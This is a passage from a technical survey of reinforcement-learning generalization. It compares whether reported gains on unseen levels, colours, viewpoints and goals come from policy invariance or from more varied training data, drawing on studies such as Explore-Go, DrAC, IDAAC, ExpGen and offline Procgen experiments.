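However, interpolation can still be hard when the space of combinations is large. A generator that attaches random shapes may be able to produce a walking robot, but it will hardly ever do so, so an agent may have trained on nothing similar. Even after wide training, the Kinetix agents struggled with the large scenes, and the XLand-MiniGrid agent scored near zero on many tasks whose rules and goal it could see.

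Good scores on these benchmarks show that an agent can recombine familiar parts across many situations, which is more than most Procgen games require. They don't show that it can handle a new kind of part or rule, no matter how many tasks are possible.

A more informative test would report scores by distance from the nearest training task. XLand already has a suitable measure of the distance between two goals, which is the share of possible combinations of true and false predicates in which one goal gives a reward and the other doesn't. If scores fell steeply as this distance grew, the agent would be relying on close resemblance to its training goals. Researchers could also remove one relation, such as "on", from all training goals and test the agent on goals that require it, but they would first have to give the agent a way to learn what the relation means.

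## How wider training coverage can produce invariance

Diverse training data can make a policy invariant, so diversity and invariance can both help explain a good score on new contexts.

### Four colours on a cross

The coloured grid world of Weltevrede and colleagues is a small example of diversity leading to invariance. The agent moves along a cross inside a 5 × 5 grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the centre, which ends the episode. In each of the four training contexts, the agent starts at the end of a different arm and the background has a different colour (blue, green, red or magenta). Since the agent cannot pass through the centre to reach another arm, the environment lets it jump between neighbouring arm ends. For example, moving right at the top of the cross takes it to the end of the right arm.

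Suppose the agent starts in the top arm when the background is blue. The table gives the share of blue states in which each action is best.

| Blue states | Down | Left | Up | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the best path | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All reachable squares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

On the best path, each colour always corresponds to one correct action, such as down for blue. Over all the reachable squares, these colour rules are right only a quarter of the time, so the agent has to use its position instead.

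PPO learns from its current behaviour, so once it has found the best paths, it trains mostly on those. In 100 training runs, PPO became nearly optimal on the four training colours but did not reliably generalize to a white background. The researchers also trained PPO with their method Explore-Go, which in this experiment began each training episode with up to eight random moves. These agents learned more slowly but reached a similar training score, and they did significantly better on the white background.

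Neither agent had seen white, and both trained on the same four contexts. The extra variety came from squares that plain PPO had mostly stopped visiting. Training a network on the same square in four colours is much like training it on one picture and three recoloured copies, so Weltevrede and colleagues describe exploration as implicit data augmentation. They measured returns on white rather than checking whether the network's output stayed constant as the colour changed, so the evidence for invariance is indirect. Still, the test kept the same starting squares and changed only the colour, which leaves few other explanations.

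### An invariance put in by hand

Designers can also create the extra variety themselves. Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen (2018) did this with a very simple video game in *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization*. A grey rectangle moves along a floor using two actions, "right" and "jump", and must jump over a white obstacle from exactly one correct distance. Changing the height of the floor and the position of the obstacle gives 1,271 tasks. The researchers trained agents on six of them and tested on the other 1,265.

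The agents solved all six training tasks but only 36 of the test tasks (2.8%). The researchers then placed the 60 × 60 game screen at a random position inside a larger black image, keeping the position fixed within each episode. With this augmentation, the agents solved up to 1,263 test tasks (99.8%). They could also jump over two obstacles in a row, which they had never done in training.

An agent can solve the training tasks in at least two ways. Suppose it has to jump when the obstacle is 15 pixels ahead. It can learn to measure this distance, or it can recognize each task from the obstacle's position and memorize where to jump, such as "obstacle at 40, jump at 25". If the whole screen moves 7 pixels to the right, the obstacle is at 47 and the correct place to jump is 32. The memorized rule fails, but the distance is still 15. With up to 441 screen positions, the agent would have to memorize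 many rules, while one rule about distance covers them all.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues say that they had to enforce this invariance manually. They knew that only the relative distance mattered, so they chose a transformation that changed absolute position but preserved that distance, and the agent learned to ignore absolute position. As with the image overlays discussed earlier, the augmentation also resembles the test, since both move the floor and the obstacle around the picture.

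The researchers tried two methods that did not require this knowledge. One, a form of meta-learning, favoured updates on one task that also helped with another. The other trained a second network to predict the current task from the agent's internal description of the screen, while training the agent to make that prediction as uncertain as possible. This adversarial training hid which task the agent was playing, but neither method generalized better than ordinary training. Removing the information that identifies a context therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the right rule.

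In this game, the agent could not have found the shifted screens by exploring the six training tasks, because it can't move the floor or the obstacle. In the coloured cross, by contrast, the agent could reach every square under every training colour.

### More exploration and a more varied buffer

Exploration can also improve test scores without any invariance. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) gives an example with an agent on an open 5 × 5 grid. During training, the agent always starts in one corner and has to reach a neighbouring corner. In the test, it starts in a third corner. The agent stores its value estimates in a table with a separate entry for each combination of square and action.

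The researchers compared two ways of exploring. The ε-greedy method takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. The upper confidence bound method (UCB) takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c√(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried action a in state s, and c sets the strength of the bonus. After 1,000 steps, the bonus is 0.26c for an action tried 100 times and 2.63c for one tried once. Both methods quickly found the best route in training. From the new corner, UCB reliably found the best route over 100 runs, while ε-greedy did much worse and varied more. Jiang and colleagues chose the exploration settings that gave the highest test returns, so this compares the two methods at their best.

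The UCB agent did better because it had learned what to do on more of the squares it met in the test. Its advantage did not come from invariance, since a tabular agent can't learn that two squares are similar. The new corner is a reachable context, as defined earlier.

Jiang and colleagues developed Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE) for image-based games. EDE distinguishes uncertainty that more experience could remove from uncertainty that would remain. An agent that can't tell which context it is in may stay unsure of an action's value however often it tries the action, so an exploration bonus for that kind of uncertainty would waste its time.

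EDE's network has several output heads, each of which predicts a range of possible returns for every action. Suppose there are two heads, and each describes the range with two equally likely values:

| Action | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | Disagreement between heads | Spread within the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Right | 3 and 3 | 7 and 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

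The last two columns are standard deviations. The heads all predict that returns from "left" vary widely, so the agent would learn little from trying it more. Their predictions for "right" differ, so EDE adds its bonus there. EDE also runs several copies of the agent with bonuses of different strengths, so some keep exploring throughout training. Jiang and colleagues call this temporally equalized exploration (TEE).

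On Procgen's easy setting, EDE's interquartile mean score was more than twice that of QR-DQN, the value-based method it builds on. Both the bonus and TEE contributed to the improvement. A bonus for total uncertainty worked much worse than one for only the disagreement between the heads. These scores don't show that EDE's policies were more invariant, since better exploration can also help an agent learn the training levels.

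EDE scored 11.7% on Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, while Rainbow with its usual exploration scored 4.3%. Crafter has no separate set of test worlds, so this result is mainly evidence of faster learning across many contexts.

In 2023, Weltevrede and colleagues looked more closely at how diverse data affects a network, using DQN and a small version of Four Rooms. They varied how long the share of random actions took to fall to its minimum, from 50,000 to 500,000 steps. The replay buffer kept all the experience, so longer exploration always made it more varied. Training scores hardly changed, but agents that explored longer did better both in reachable contexts and in contexts with unfamiliar doorways.

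When training continued to a million steps, test scores began to fall after exploration had ended and the buffer was filling with repetitive experience. The researchers then sampled evenly from the distinct state-action pairs in the buffer, regardless of how often each had occurred. With this change, test scores kept rising.

To find the source of the benefit, they froze the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer of the networks trained with the shortest and longest exploration periods. They replaced the later layers and trained the new ones only on the narrow data that a nearly optimal agent produces. Both networks recovered their original test scores, so the one trained with more exploration still scored higher. The scores did not recover when only the convolutional layers were frozen. The more varied data from longer exploration had therefore changed how the network represented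 a state, and this change survived later training on narrow data. This result is stronger evidence than a test score alone that diverse data can have a lasting effect on the policy.

### Explore-Go step by step

Explore-Go applies exploration at the start of each training episode:

1. Draw a whole number k at random, up to a chosen maximum K.
2. Take k steps with a policy that ignores the task's rewards and only tries to reach new states.
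3. Treat the resulting state as the start of the episode, and clear any memory the main agent has.
4. Let the main agent play from there, and train it only on the experience after this point.

The test has no exploration phase. In simple environments, the exploring policy can choose actions at random. In the larger Four Rooms experiments, it received a bonus the first time it tried an action in a given state during an episode, and the bonus shrank as such attempts accumulated over all of training.

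Explore-Go works with on-policy algorithms such as PPO because the main agent still learns from its own current behaviour, but starts from more states. EDE changes how the agent acts throughout an episode, so PPO could not use the resulting data in the same way. With PPO, Explore-Go requires a second agent for the exploration phase, and this agent can learn from the steps that the main agent discards.

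Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 Four Rooms contexts and tested them on 200 unreachable ones, whose doorway arrangements did not appear in training. K was 50, and episodes lasted at most 100 steps. Over 20 runs, Explore-Go improved the test scores of both DQN and PPO, even though it lowered PPO's training score. All agents had the same total number of environment steps, including exploration steps, so the Explore-Go agents trained on less data.

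Explore-Go can't give the agent direct practice in these test contexts, so any benefit must come from what the network learns by seeing the same 200 layouts from more positions. K mattered little within a broad range, but too small a value gave too little variety in starting states, and too large a value left the agent little time to practise the task.

Explore-Go also helped in a first-person maze based on the game *Doom*, where the goal had four possible positions in training and 14 in testing. Results on DM Control were less consistent. With camera images as input, Explore-Go clearly improved generalization in a task where a robotic finger turns an object. When the agents received numerical states, the advantage was slight and of doubtful statistical significance. Most of these tasks involve reaching a particular place or position, so it is unclear how much the method would help with other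 kinds of task.

### When more exploration generalizes worse

Weltevrede and colleagues added TEE to DQN in Four Rooms to test whether wider coverage alone improves generalization. The TEE agent tried a larger share of the possible state-action pairs than the Explore-Go agent, but it did worse on new contexts. Its value estimates were also much less accurate. They could measure this error exactly because Four Rooms is small enough to calculate the true optimal value of every reachable state. Giving DQN a stronger exploration bonus had similar results. TEE is only one component of EDE, so this comparison doesn't rank Explore-Go against the full method.

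The value error arises because Q-learning uses the Bellman equation to compute its training targets, which therefore depend on an estimate of the next state's value. Suppose an exploratory move earns no reward and leads to a state whose true value is 0.90. If the agent has rarely practised from that state and estimates its value at 0.40, then with γ = 0.99 the target is 0.396 instead of 0.891. Exploration often leads to such states without trying the actions that the agent itself would choose there. Explore-Go lets the main agent continue from the new state, so it can learn what its own actions are worth there.

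Inaccurate targets can also undo the benefit of varied data. If the target for a square in the coloured cross is correct on a blue background but wrong on a green one, the network can fit both targets only by using the colour, which it should ignore.

Two further experiments in Four Rooms fit this account. Adding a small amount of random experience to DQN's buffer slightly improved its test score but increased its value error. Adding Explore-Go's discarded exploration steps to its buffer also increased value error, but lowered the test score. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not fully isolate or prove the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Explore-Go changes both which states the agent trains on and how accurate its values are.

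### A theorem about symmetry

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) link training coverage to invariance mathematically in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*. They study policy distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to copy the outputs of a trained policy (the teacher). The student does not need to estimate values itself.

The main example is a robot arm with two joints that has to reach a target. Each context places the arm's shoulder at a different point on a circle around the target and rotates the whole arm to match. The same joint torques work at every rotation, so the best policy is invariant to rotation. The agent trains at a few evenly spaced rotations, such as 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and can be tested at any angle.

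The theorem limits how far the student's expected return J can fall below the best possible return J*. With a chosen level of probability,

J* − J ≤ L × (κC₁ + C₂/√N)

Here N is the number of students whose outputs are averaged, and κ measures the largest gap between a possible test rotation and the nearest training rotation. L depends on the discount factor and on how smoothly rewards, transitions and the policy change. C₁ and C₂ depend on the network and the training data, among other things.

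The proof, which builds on a 2024 result by Gerken and Kessel, shows that a sufficiently large ensemble trained on some of the rotations becomes approximately invariant to all of them, with an error proportional to κ. More complete coverage reduces κ, and averaging more students reduces the effect of random differences between networks.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions:

- The situations that the best policy meets in the test are exact transformations of those in training, and the best action stays the same under each transformation.
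- The teacher is optimal in the training contexts, and the student learns from every state the teacher visits there.
- The networks are infinitely wide, and each policy outputs a single number without randomness.
- Rewards, transitions and policies change smoothly enough for the bound to hold.

Even then, the theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, and that limit could be too high to be useful. A smaller κ lowers the limit only if the other constants don't grow enough to cancel the reduction.

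Weltevrede and colleagues therefore tested the idea with ordinary networks. For rotations, κ equals 2 sin(δ/2), where δ is the largest angle between a test rotation and its nearest training rotation. The returns are averages over 20 runs with a single student.

| Training rotations | δ | κ | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 45° | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
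| 8 | 22.5° | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

The training returns were almost identical, but the test return rose steeply with coverage. Ensembles also helped, raising the test return with four training rotations from 0.78 for one student to 0.86 for ten and 0.98 for 100. Even an ensemble of 100 students trained on four rotations scored lower on average than one student trained on eight.

In the first experiment, better coverage required more training contexts. A second experiment kept the same four shoulder positions but gave each context its own starting pose. Training on the teacher's movements from these four starts gave a test return of 0.39. Adding rotated copies of the poses, so that the data covered the symmetry, raised the return to 0.48, and adding the same number of random poses instead raised it to 0.49. The benefit therefore did not depend on matching the symmetry exactly, so the result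 is more relevant to environments whose symmetries are unknown.

Four Rooms has no obvious symmetry of this kind, so it violates most of the theorem's assumptions. The teacher there was a PPO agent trained with Explore-Go, which reached the goal in 92% of training contexts and 74% of unreachable test contexts. The researchers compared three sets of states for training the student: one from the teacher's ordinary play, one from its play after an exploration phase, and one split equally between ordinary play and pure exploration. The last two sets, which were more varied, gave better test scores, and ensembles of ten students did better than single students. An ensemble trained on the teacher's play after exploration generalized significantly better than the teacher itself, but this took about 12% more steps in the environment.

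The mixed set also helps to separate the effect of covering more states from the effect of learning accurate actions. In distillation, the student learned what the teacher would do in each state, even where the exploring policy had acted differently. In a parallel test of behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions, the student saw the same states but also learned the exploring policy's actions. The mixed data helped in distillation but did considerably worse in behaviour cloning. The two methods used different training losses, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the main difference was whether the student learned good actions for those states.

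## Whether reported gains come from invariance or from training diversity

When a new method scores higher on unseen contexts, there are at least four possible explanations. The policy may ignore more of the irrelevant features. It may have trained on more varied data. It may have learned the task better in both familiar and new contexts. Or it may act more sensibly during the test, by adapting or exploring when it is unsure what to do. A test score alone can't distinguish these explanations, but further experiments can, because each explanation would lead to different results.

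| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy ignores irrelevant features | Change only the background of a recorded screen | The new policy's action probabilities change less than the old one's |
| Training was more varied | Train both methods on the same contexts and states | The advantage disappears |
| The agent learned the task better | Compare training scores | Training and test scores rise together |
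| The agent explores or adapts in the test | Clear its memory or remove its exploration during the test | The advantage disappears |

Several of these can be true at once, since varied training can itself produce invariance.

### Swapping the background under a trained policy

In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) measured invariance directly in Procgen agents. Their method, DrAC, addresses a problem caused by altering PPO's training images. PPO uses the ratio of an action's probability under the current policy to its probability when the agent acted. If the policy gave "jump" a probability of 0.5 on the original screen but gives it 0.1 on a recoloured copy, the ratio is 0.2, although it should be 1 because the network hasn't changed yet.

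DrAC therefore computes PPO's objective on the original screens and uses the altered ones only in two penalties:

G_π = KL[π(a | s), π(a | f(s))]

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s)))²

Here f(s) is the altered screen, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of action probabilities are identical. The penalties train the network to give the same outputs for the original and altered screens. RAD uses the same alterations without the penalties, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the invariance penalties. The scores below are percentages of PPO's score, averaged over the 16 games. All agents trained on 200 levels.

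| Method | Choice of alteration | Penalties | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | No | 100 | 100 |
| RAD | Best for each game | No | 109 | 131 |
| DrAC | Best for each game | Yes | 120 | 138 |
| UCB-RAD | Automatic | No | 105 | 126 |
| UCB-DrAC | Automatic | Yes | 119 | 140 |

Altering the images raised RAD's test score by 31% and its training score by only 9%, so most of that gain was specific to new levels. Adding the penalties, which explicitly enforce invariance, raised the training score by another 10% and the test score by 5% with the best alterations, and by 13% and 11% with automatic selection. The penalties therefore helped on familiar levels at least as much as on new ones, as one would expect if the agent had simply learned the task better. The faulty ratio may explain this. In Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, RAD scored well below plain PPO when it used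 strong alterations without the penalties.

To test whether the policies ignored the background, the researchers replaced only the background in screens from training levels with one from another Procgen game. They measured the change in action probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The average was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC. For comparison, the divergence is 0.26, if the logarithms are natural, for the character described earlier, which jumps with probability 0.95 on a black background and 0.30 on a purple one.

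Another test examined the network's internal features, the numbers it computes from the screen before choosing an action. Each screen is matched to the one with the closest features in an episode with the same layout but a new background, and that screen is then matched back to the first episode. If the features capture only what matters, the second match should return the original screen. It did for 20.5% of screens with PPO, 24.4% with RAD and 27.7% with UCB-DrAC.

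These measurements show that UCB-DrAC's policy is less sensitive to backgrounds, though they still affect it substantially. The measurements don't show how much of the 40% improvement over PPO comes from this reduced sensitivity, because UCB-DrAC also learned the training levels better, and new Procgen levels differ in layout as well as artwork.

### Why predicting the return can spoil a policy

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced some of this sensitivity to the value function, which usually shares a network with the policy. In Ninja, two levels can open with equivalent scenes that both call for a move to the right. A PPO agent finished one such level in 24 steps and the other in 50. Finishing earns 10 points, so with γ = 0.99 the opening scene is worth

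10 × 0.99²⁴ ≈ 7.9 in the short level, and

10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.1 in the long one.

The agent can't see the rest of the level, but it can learn that the short level has a black background and the long level a blue one. This association improves its predictions on the training levels but not on new ones. Because the policy uses the same features, it may start reacting to backgrounds too.

Their first algorithm, DAAC, gives the policy and the value function separate networks. The policy network also learns to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. Moving right can have the same advantage in both Ninja levels even though their values differ. Their second algorithm, IDAAC, adds an invariance loss. An extra network is trained to predict which of two screens came earlier in an episode, and the policy network is trained to produce features that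 make this prediction impossible, which removes information about how much of the level remains.

| Method | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

These scores are again percentages of PPO's, with standard deviations of about 6. DAAC scored lower than PPG on the training levels but higher on new ones, so better learning on the training levels can't explain its lead over PPG. More contexts can't explain it either, because all three methods trained on the same 200 levels. IDAAC's explicit invariance loss added only 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs, so it accounts for almost none of IDAAC's improvement over PPO. This isn't evidence against invariance in general, because separating the networks may itself make the policy less sensitive to the level.

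Raileanu and Fergus report that IDAAC's features and predictions are more robust to cosmetic changes. They also found that after PPO trained on 200 levels, its value estimates rose almost linearly towards the end of a Ninja episode, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps remained. This pattern disappeared after training on 10,000 levels, so more varied training had apparently removed some of the level-specific knowledge without any loss term that encourages invariance.

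Across six training sets of 200 to 10,000 levels, PPO agents with larger errors in their value estimates also had higher test scores. This correlation is weak evidence that accurate values cause overfitting, because the number of levels can affect both. More levels make values harder to memorize and also give the policy more to learn from.

### Naming the training level from the network's features

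A policy can depend on the level in ways that swapping the background would not reveal. In *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested for such dependence in general. They trained a simple linear classifier to identify which of 200 levels the agent was in from its internal features on a single screen. With ordinary PPO, the classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

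The researchers connect this figure to the generalization gap through mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They use a bound that Bertran and colleagues proved in 2020:

gap ≤ √(2D² × MI / |L|)

MI is the mutual information between the policy and the identity of the training level, |L| is the number of training levels, and returns lie between −D/2 and D/2.

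The bound includes both explanations, since reducing MI makes the policy less specific to each level and increasing |L| adds training diversity. Suppose D is 10 and the policy reveals the level perfectly, so MI is at its maximum, ln |L|. With 200 levels the bound is √(200 × 5.3 / 200) ≈ 2.3. With 10,000 levels it is √(200 × 9.2 / 10,000) ≈ 0.43. More levels can therefore guarantee a small gap even if the policy still distinguishes every one.

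Garcin and colleagues varied how often the agent practised each level. PLR favours levels with poor value estimates, so the agent spends less time on levels whose values the network has already memorized. PLR lowered the classifier's accuracy to 34%, and a strategy aimed directly at reducing MI lowered it to 23%. Across all games and methods, MI and the generalization gap had a rank correlation of 0.53, which means that for two results picked at random, the one with the higher MI also has the larger gap about three times out of four.

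This strong association doesn't establish that level information causes the gap. Part of the association may come from differences between games. In Maze, the classifier's accuracy stayed above 80% under every strategy and the gap barely changed. Each level has a unique layout, which is fully visible on the screen and which the agent needs to find its way. In BigFish, accuracy fell from 80% to below 20%, the gap shrank and test scores rose. Many BigFish levels look alike, so an agent can play well without knowing which one it is in.

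The changes within a game are better evidence because the researchers caused them deliberately. However, a new sampling strategy changes what the agent practises as well as what can be inferred from its features. The direct strategy produced the smallest generalization gap, but it harmed training so much that test performance did not improve. PLR raised the training score slightly and the test score by much more, which is hard to explain by better learning alone.

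The classifier also detects information in the features even if the policy doesn't use it. A network might encode the background but ignore it when choosing an action. A cleaner test would remove the information without changing the training data. IDAAC's extra loss was one such attempt, and it had little effect. The adversarial network in the jumping game was another, and it hid the task's identity without improving generalization. Both results suggest that level information in the features is a useful sign of overfitting, but that removing it does not reliably improve generalization.

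### More levels or more data

In online RL, an agent's behaviour determines its data, so it is hard to change only the variety of the data. Offline learning makes this easier because researchers can fix the recordings in advance. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) used recordings of trained PPO agents playing Procgen. In one experiment, they kept the data at 1 million steps and raised the number of levels from 200 to 100,000. Training scores barely changed, while test scores rose substantially for every method. In the other, they kept 200 levels and raised the data from 1 million to 10 million steps. Training and test scores both rose slightly, and the gap between them stayed about the same.

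This is some of the clearest evidence that the variety of training contexts matters more than the amount of experience. Better learning of the training levels can't explain the first result, and neither can a new objective, since the algorithms and their settings stayed the same.

The teachers also changed with the number of levels, because Mediratta and colleagues trained and recorded new PPO agents on each set. An agent trained on 100,000 levels probably relies less on the quirks of any one level than an agent trained on 200, and a student that copies its actions may benefit. Recording a single teacher on every set of levels would have removed this difference. The largest set is also less varied than its label suggests. Its one million steps average only 10 per level, fewer than most episodes last, so the recordings probably cover only some of the 100,000 levels.

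More varied training data doesn't help every algorithm. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that adding data from other tasks to a dataset lowered the scores of three offline methods, by more than half on a simulated humanoid, even though the original data remained. Plain TD3, an off-policy algorithm not designed for offline learning, improved with the same additions.

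The best algorithm for learning from varied data may also depend on the quality of the recordings. In Mediratta and colleagues' tests, copying the recorded actions generalized better than more sophisticated offline methods. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the opposite for teams of agents trained on recordings of mixed quality, and attributes this to the mixed quality. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mediratta and colleagues also tested a mixture of expert and weaker play, and copying still generalized better.

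Adding training levels can also make agents invariant to the wrong things. Garcin and colleagues trained agents in grid-world caves where patches of moss tended to mark the way to a hidden goal. Methods that generated extra levels without preserving this pattern had small generalization gaps, but only because they did poorly on both the original training levels and new ones. Randomly placed moss is not worth following, so the extra levels may have made the agents ignore a useful clue. The researchers' own generator learned to imitate the 512 original levels. Agents trained with it earned 1.25 times the return of the next best method on new caves, although each method had only three training runs.

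### Coverage without invariance

*Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates* (Corrado and Hanna, 2023) studies a type of augmentation that produces new situations instead of new images of old ones. In the experiments, a simulated robot arm has to push, slide, lift or turn an object. The algorithm creates a new step from each recorded one by replacing the goal and recalculating the reward. The physics don't depend on the goal, so the new step could have happened. "Dynamics-invariant" refers to this property of the data, though the policy must still respond to the goal.

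Replacing goals covers more combinations of states and goals, and it can also increase the reward density, the share of stored steps in which the object is at the goal. To separate these effects, Corrado and Hanna compared ordinary replacement with a version that never puts the new goal at the object's position, so it adds coverage but no extra successes. In sliding, lifting and turning, the agents learned as fast with this version as with ordinary replacement. In pushing, coverage alone gave only part of the benefit. Most of these experiments measured learning speed.

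Further experiments tested generalization. For pushing, sliding and lifting, the agents trained with goals from one quarter of the available region and were tested on all of it. Coverage again accounted for most of the improvement, and extra rewards made little difference. Rewards mattered more in a simpler task, in which a dot moves to a goal on a plane. There, coverage alone helped about as much as doubling the real experience. When 5% of the artificial records also showed the dot at its goal, the agents did better than agents with eight times the real experience. Reward density can therefore matter a great deal when success is otherwise rare.

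These results support training diversity as an explanation separate from invariance, because the method does not encourage the policy to ignore any of its input. How relevant they are to unfamiliar goals depends on where the replacement goals come from. If the algorithm draws them from the whole region, the agent has effectively trained on the test goals. Corrado and Hanna left out visual augmentations, reasoning that a recoloured picture shows the same state and so adds no real coverage.

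### Ten thousand scenes without a robot

In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025) varied the amount of visual data and the training objective in separate experiments. Their robots learn by imitating human demonstrations rather than by trial and error, but the visual problem is the same. A robot that can put a pen in a cup may fail when someone moves the camera.

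Besides demonstrations, the researchers used still scenes photographed or rendered from several viewpoints, under different lighting and with different clutter. These pictures contain no actions. A contrastive loss pulls together the network's features for pictures of the same state and pushes apart the features for different states. With this objective in place, success from new camera positions rose with the number of scenes and with the number of altered versions of each:

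| Still scenes | Versions of each | Success from new camera positions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.48 |

Increasing the number of scenes a hundredfold raised the success rate from 0.27 to 0.43. The added scenes contain no actions, so they can only have changed how the network processes visual input, not taught the robot more about handling a pen. In this case, diversity seems to have helped by giving the invariance objective more examples.

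The other experiment kept the data the same and changed the objective. All the robots could learn from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings. From new viewpoints, ordinary imitation with DROID had success rates of 0.20 for putting a pen in a cup and 0.30 for putting a book in a container. With the new objectives, the rates were 0.60 and 0.70. Each method had 20 attempts in the real-world tests, so the pen rates correspond to about 4 and 12 successes. The sample is small, but the difference is large and can't come from more varied data.

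The gain may not come entirely from invariance, though. The full method also trains the network to predict how the camera moved between two pictures and where the important objects are. Predicting the camera's movement requires information about the viewpoint, which a fully invariant network would discard. Adding these extra tasks raised success from new viewpoints by 0.25 on average, so some of the gain may come from retaining information about the viewpoint.

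### When the agent needs what it would have to ignore

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, argue that invariance can't solve games such as Maze. They illustrate this with a version of Maze that hides the walls and the goal. The screen shows almost nothing about which maze the agent is in, so in one sense it is as invariant as possible. They trained an agent with memory on 128 of these mazes. It solved 85% of them but did no better than a random policy on new ones. The agent could apparently recognize a maze by bumping into its walls and then follow a memorized route.

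Ordinary Maze has the opposite problem. The walls are visible, and although the agent can safely ignore their colour, it must use their positions. Those positions also identify the level, so the agent can memorize each level's solution.

Zisselman and colleagues looked for a behaviour that would be harder to memorize. They trained agents to visit as many different states as possible, with no reward for reaching the goal. At each step, the agent's reward was

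r = log(distance from the current screen to its k-th nearest earlier screen)

where k is a small fixed number and the earlier screens come from the same episode. Returning to a familiar place earns little, and reaching a new one earns more. With 200 training levels, exploration transferred to new levels far better than ordinary reward-seeking:

| Game | Gap when exploring | Gap when seeking the game's reward |
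|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

Their algorithm, ExpGen, trains several reward-seeking policies and one exploring policy. At test time, if the reward-seeking policies agree on an action, the agent takes it. If they disagree, the exploring policy moves the agent somewhere else, where they may agree again. LEEP also responds to disagreement, but with more random actions. In a maze, random steps tend to cancel out, while a policy trained to explore keeps moving into new corridors.

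ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, while the best earlier method solved 66%. It also solved 74% of new Heist levels. Judging by Keshari's scores for random play, a random agent reaches the gem in about a third of new Heist levels, so 74% is still a large improvement over chance.

ExpGen trained on the same 200 levels, so a larger set of levels can't explain the gain. However, it also trains an additional network, which learned from parts of the levels that a reward-seeking agent might skip. The result therefore supports exploration at test time, but the exploring policy itself depends on varied experience during training. Combining ExpGen with IDAAC gave the best results across all 16 games, which suggests that the two methods help in different games.

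Keshari's tests provide simpler evidence that the way agents choose actions during testing affects their scores. In Heist, the same trained networks scored 2.9 on new levels when they sampled their actions and 0.5 when they always took the likeliest one. The data and features were the same in both cases. One reason may be that several of Procgen's 15 buttons do the same thing, which can split a policy's preference for one move between them. Keshari therefore added up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before choosing the likeliest move. The agents still scored below random play in both Heist and Miner, so some of their ability to handle new levels seems to depend on choosing actions randomly.

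### The evidence for each type of shift

The case for invariance is strongest when only the appearance changes, because the right action stays the same and researchers can swap a background and measure the effect. In this setting, Yang and colleagues' objective helped with the data held fixed. Diversity also matters, because a network needs examples of what to ignore. In the earlier experiments with moving distractors, adding training environments improved CRESP-T's performance on new colours but not DrQ's, so varied images were not enough without an objective that made use of them.

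For new layouts, the evidence favours training diversity as the source of gains. The CoinRun and Procgen curves and Mediratta and colleagues' offline experiment show test scores rising with the number of training levels. Invariance to artwork helps in games such as BigFish, but a policy for Maze has to respond to the features that distinguish one level from another. ExpGen's results on Maze suggest that once the training levels are fixed, improving how the agent acts under uncertainty can help more than adding another invariance loss.

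When the physics change, ignoring the context can be a mistake. For example, an agent driving a cart whose motor may be reversed has to observe the context or adapt within the episode. If one cautious policy works in every setting, training on varied settings can be enough.

There is less evidence about generalization to new goals. Corrado and Hanna's results favour coverage as the explanation for gains, and the policy must not be invariant to the goal. It may still need to ignore other things that change with the goal, but their experiments did not test this.

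### Comparisons that change too much at once

Many headline results can't show whether the gain came from invariance or from training diversity, because the methods being compared differ in both their data and their objective, or in some other important way.

| Comparison | What differs | A more informative comparison |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-DrAC and PPO | Altered images and invariance penalties | UCB-DrAC and UCB-RAD |
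| IDAAC and PPO | Separate networks, advantage prediction and an invariance loss | IDAAC and DAAC |
| SODA with overlays and RAD | Added photographs and a new objective | Both objectives with the same photographs |
| Yang and colleagues' full method and plain imitation | Added scenes, a contrastive loss and extra prediction tasks | Different objectives on the DROID data |
| ExpGen and PPO | Several policies, exploration training and exploration in the test | The same policies with random actions when they disagree |
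| Offline agents trained on 200 and 100,000 levels | The levels and the agent that recorded them | One recording agent for both sets |

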